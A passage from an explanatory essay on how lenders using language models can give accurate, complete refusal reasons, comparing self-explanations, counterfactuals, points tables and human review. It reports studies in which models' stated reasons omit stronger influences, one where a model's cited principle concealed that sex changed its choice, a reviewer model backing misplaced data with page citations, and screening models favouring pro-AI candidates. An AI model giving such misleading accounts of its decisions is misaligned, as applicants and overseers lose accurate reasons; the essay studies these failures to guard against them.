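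Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, and a federal court can impose penalties if it doesn't. By then the provider may already have retired the model. A lender that deletes its files after 25 months could also face a claim in the fourth year with no copy of the application or the scores.

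## What else could supply accurate reasons?

A lender can find reasons without attribution scores by having the language model write them, searching for a change that would have reversed the decision, or having a points table or a person decide instead. For a refusal notice, the points table is the strongest option because the model only copies facts out of the documents, and the lender can read the reasons directly from the points.

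### Reasons the model writes itself

The reasons a model gives for its own decision are easy to obtain and usually specific, but they are likely to fail legal tests of accuracy and completeness. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models match each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers and list the three client facts, out of 18, that had most influenced the choice. The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, then changed one fact at a time and counted how often the recommendation changed. In 58% of responses, a fact the model had left out had more effect than one it had listed.

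Changing one of the three named facts altered the recommendation 58% of the time on average, compared with 56% for one of the three strongest omitted facts. A notice based on such a list could therefore easily omit a principal reason. Some of the gaps must be noise, because each fact was tested in only three runs. Changing one fact at a time also understates the effect of overlapping facts, as leave-one-out does.

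More reasoning helped in a second test, which kept one fact and blanked out the other 17. By that measure, GPT-5.4 omitted a stronger fact in 76% of responses without reasoning and 40% at its highest reasoning setting.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They gave 18 models cases such as whether an employee would leave a company or a patient had heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

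gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the percentage reduction in wrong predictions, so an improvement from 70% to 79% correct is a gain of 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. So models probably have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

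But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and for the strongest models the figure was still around 7%. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. An employer that received an explanation like that would have no hint that sex had mattered. (This was not the general pattern. In a task about predicting income, explanations were no more misleading when race, sex or age changed than when they didn't.)

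*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model for an explanation can affect its decision. A lender that wants the model's reasons should therefore ask for them in the same way on every application, rather than waiting until it has refused one.

### Training a model to explain

Cheng and colleagues tried to tie the explanation to the decision through training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on US mortgage applications from 2024 to reason, then write an explanation, then decide. The training rewarded the whole sequence when the decision matched the real lender's. For the version that writes to loan officers, agreement with the lenders rose from 63% to 85%. Three loan professionals preferred its explanations to the untrained model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and consumers preferred the consumer version's explanations in 78% of 536 comparisons.

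None of these results measures faithfulness. Writing the explanation first lets it influence the decision but doesn't ensure that it does, because the model can still read the application when it produces "Approved" or "Denied". An explanation that gives the wrong reason also earns the full reward if the decision that follows is right.

A second round of training, for the consumer version, rewarded only readability and politeness. Cheng and colleagues regard the decisions as essentially unchanged because a combined measure of accuracy stayed the same. Yet their precision and recall figures imply that the consumer version's approval rate rose from about 75% to 88%, while the officer version approved about 74% of the same applications. The two versions must have decided at least one application in eight differently. If a lender made decisions with the officer version and wrote its letters with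 the consumer version, some letters would explain refusals that the consumer version would not have made.

### One true reason may not be enough

A model can more easily explain a decision based on written rules that it can read. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 models on seven sets of such rules, including US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which alone disqualified them. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that their assets were too high and cited the right regulation, but didn't mention the home. If they reduced their assets and reapplied, they would be refused again because of the home.

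Arunkumar V tests whether changing the facts an explanation names, while leaving the request unchanged, could reverse the refusal. When several reasons are each enough to refuse, the explanation has to name at least one fact from each. On refusals of this kind, the commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time, and open models of up to 21 billion parameters passed 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models passed 84% of the time on average.

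Checking whether the stated reasons were true separated passing explanations from failing ones no better than a coin toss, because most of the failing explanations were true but incomplete. Adding an instruction to name every rule behind the refusal worked much better, raising the pass rates of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points.

The standard for passing is also lenient, because the explanation need not state a change that would reverse the refusal. When three small models generated instructions on exactly what to change, following them would have reversed only 17% to 21% of refusals.

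Regulation B does not require a lender to give advice that works. But a lender that applied rules like these and named only the assets would fail the regulation's completeness test, because ownership of the home was equally a principal reason. In the study, the best open model's pass rate fell from 97% to 58% without access to the rules. When a language model makes the decision itself, no written rules are available.

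### Changes that would have reversed the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) applied counterfactual explanations to European data protection law. It describes the ideal explanation as the smallest change to the applicant's facts that would change the result.

Take the invented borrower from the first section, who has been in her job for four months, earns $900 a week, has made two late payments and wants a loan for car repair. Suppose the lender uses this points table and approves anyone with at least 100 points:

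| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Time in job | Under 6 months 10; 6 to 23 months 22; 2 to 4 years 38; 5 years or more 50 |
| Late payments in the past year | None 45; one 30; two or more 15 |
| Weekly income | Under $700 15; $700 to $999 30; $1,000 to $1,499 40; $1,500 or more 55 |
| Purpose | Car repair 20; other 15 |

She gets 10 + 15 + 30 + 20 = 75 points. She would have had 103 with two years in her job, 105 with a clean payment record, or exactly 100 with an income of $1,500. Six months in the job combined with only one late payment would also have been enough, giving her 102. All four statements are true, and the lender has to choose which to give her.

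To find the smallest change, the lender needs a common scale for months, dollars and late payments. Barocas and colleagues report that researchers have mostly settled on this one:

distance = Σᵢ |new value of fact i − old value| / MADᵢ

MADᵢ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of applicants from the median on fact i, so the "smallest" change depends on who else applied. The 2017 paper accepts that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the closest one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, from sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous.

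A change that would reverse a refusal can differ from the reason for it, as the borrower's income shows. Suppose applicants who only just pass average 29 points for income. She has 30, so by one of Regulation B's two official methods her income didn't count against her. The lender could truthfully tell her, "You would have been approved with $1,500 a week", but "income" would be a false reason for the refusal. A lender can also omit a real reason, as it would if it mentioned only her late payments and left out her short employment.

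More seriously, Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual could conceal that a decision depended largely on race. The search for the easiest change skips anything the applicant can't change, so it could leave her believing that she had controlled the outcome. A counterfactual can therefore accompany the principal reasons in a Regulation B notice but can't replace them. Counterfactuals fit European law better, because the Court of Justice suggested this form of explanation.

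With a language model, the lender finds counterfactuals by editing the application and running the model again, several times per edit if its answers vary. An application with 20 facts has 20 single facts to change, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, before counting the different values each fact could take.

Instead of searching for a change that would reverse the decision, one could ask the model to propose one. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using seven models and simplified data about income, house prices and heart disease. They had each model's decision for every possible combination of facts, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse it. On the income data, 97% of the changes the models proposed did reverse the decision, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house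 worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, only 36% of the proposals on the income data reversed the decision.

Those models are now old, and Arunkumar V cites *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) as evidence that larger models do better. But the lender can test each proposed change by running the model once more, so it has little excuse for sending an untested one.

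A tested counterfactual can still go out of date if the lender replaces its model. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat the counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan even under a new model. Without such a promise, an applicant could spend two years in a job to meet the stated condition and still be refused.

### Extract the facts, then score them

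In a two-stage design the language model never sees the question "approve or deny?". It fills in a fixed list of facts, each with the passage it came from, and ordinary software adds up the points. For the same borrower, compared with applicants who only just passed, the result is:

| Fact | Passage in the file | Her points | Average of just-approved applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
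| Time in job | "Employed 4 months" | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Late payments | "Two late payments" | 15 | 26 | 11 |
| Weekly income | "Income $900 a week" | 30 | 29 | −1 |
| Purpose | "Loan for car repair" | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| Total | | 75 | 102 | 27 |

Her principal reasons are length of employment and late payments. The other two facts helped her slightly. This is the calculation that the CFPB's comment describes, so the lender doesn't have to argue that it is "substantially similar". It involves no sampling, and an opposing expert can repeat it by hand. A scorecard developed and validated on the lender's own borrowers can also qualify as a statistically sound system under Regulation B.

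The model can still extract a fact incorrectly. If it records "4 years" instead of "4 months", the borrower gets 38 points for employment and passes with 103. The reverse mistake could lead the lender to refuse someone who should have passed. The reason in her notice would match the factor scored, but the refusal would be based on a false fact. She might notice the mistake, because "length of employment" would puzzle someone who has been in her job for four years. Applicants are much less likely to report mistakes in their favour, so complaints alone will give the lender a distorted picture of its errors.

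Published error rates vary widely depending on the documents. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) reports that extracted values matched the correct ones 73.3% of the time, and 80.5% after a second model checked and corrected them. Loan files are more uniform than many documents and models have improved since, so a lender could expect to do better. It would need to, because even if a model extracts 20 facts and gets each right 99% of the time, with independent errors, only 82% of files are entirely correct.

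Review by a second model is not a dependable safeguard by itself. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) planted errors in a table of extracted data and had a language model review it. The model missed nine of ten wrong publication dates and every entry that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and it cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries.

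Conventional software can catch some errors. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), which extracts facts from criminal judgments, matches the model's output against the original text to deal with invented wording. A lender could similarly reject any value whose supporting passage doesn't appear in the file. That check would miss a real passage about the wrong person, such as one saying that a co-applicant has been in a job for four months. A person has to check for those errors. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) gives each extracted field its own trust score, which could help the reviewer decide where to look.

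The design also fails if the list includes judgements such as "Job stability, from 1 to 5", which have no right answer to check, unlike facts such as "Start date of current job". If a low rating causes the refusal, the lender has to explain the rating, which brings back the original problem.

Employers will find this harder to avoid, since they often want ratings of qualities such as leadership. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that models screening CVs favoured candidates who expressed trust in AI over others who were equally qualified. It tests scoring each criterion separately as a remedy, because irrelevant cues can affect a single overall judgement. Separate scores narrow the question, but each is still a language model's judgement. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) instead starts with a model's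 overall score and splits it into scores for individual features. It infers these from the model's stated justifications, so they are only as faithful as those justifications.

When the useful information is already in named fields, replacing a language model with a conventional model may reduce accuracy only slightly, or even improve it. In Cheng and colleagues' mortgage data, gradient boosting, a conventional method, agreed with lenders' decisions 88% of the time, compared with 85% for their trained language model and 64% for GPT-5. AlMarri and colleagues found that a conventional model's predictions were better alone than when averaged with a language model's.

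Gradient boosting is not a transparent scorecard, though. Logistic regression, the closest model to a scorecard in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, scored only 75%, about what a lender would get by approving everybody. This suspiciously low figure probably overstates how much performance a lender would lose by using a scorecard, because one with sensible bands, like the one above, can capture patterns that a plain logistic regression misses.

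Neither dataset contained the letters and bank statements that make a language model attractive. Suppose the borrower's file also shows that she spent six years in the same trade before her new job. A language model could take that into account, while the scorecard gives her 10 points either way. The lender can add "years in trade" to the list, but only after someone notices that it matters.

### A person who reads the model's output

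The last alternative is for a loan officer or recruiter to treat the language model's output as advice, make the decision herself and give her own reasons. But people can be wrong about why they decided as they did. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers choosing among identical stockings tended to pick the pair on the right, and none gave its position as a reason.

The larger difficulty is that the model influences the human reviewer. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who received hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI picked its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates. Research reviewed by Roy and colleagues likewise found that a human in the loop is "not a uniform safeguard". A reviewer who follows a recommendation and then searches the file for supporting facts will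 produce specific, plausible reasons that didn't cause the refusal.

A lender can measure this influence by hiding the recommendation on a random sample of files. Suppose officers refuse 40 of every 100 applicants when they see the model's "deny", and 25 of every 100 similar applicants when they don't. Then at least 15 of the 40 refusals happened because of the recommendation. The lender can't tell which ones, so it can't be confident that the officer's stated reasons are complete for any of the 40.

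It is better for the loan officer to read the file and record her decision and reasons before she sees the model's output. If she had already decided to refuse, her recorded reasons still explain the refusal. If she changes an approval to a refusal after seeing the output, she has to identify the fact that persuaded her and check it in the file. If she saw only a score, the lender has to explain the score. This process takes about as long as working without a model, and many lenders adopted one to save that time.

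### Where attribution still helps

Attribution works best when it is used to find possible influences that a person or another test can check. During development, for example, it might flag a loan's identification number or the word "softball". If the flag is wrong, the developer wastes a few test runs, but nobody receives a false notice.

Attribution can also help a reviewer check facts that a model extracts from an application. If the model extracts "four months" as the applicant's time in a job, attribution on that answer should point to the words it came from. A high score on the co-applicant's employment line would be a good reason to open the file, since the model may have used the wrong person's details. The reviewer can check this by reading the line, but she can't find out why a model output "deny" that way.

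In a search for counterfactuals, attribution can determine which of the 1,140 sets of three facts to try first. Shapley values work better for this than leave-one-out, which can miss overlapping facts.

Finally, a lender can compare attribution with the reasons an officer gives or a model generates, and test any fact on which they conflict before sending the letter.
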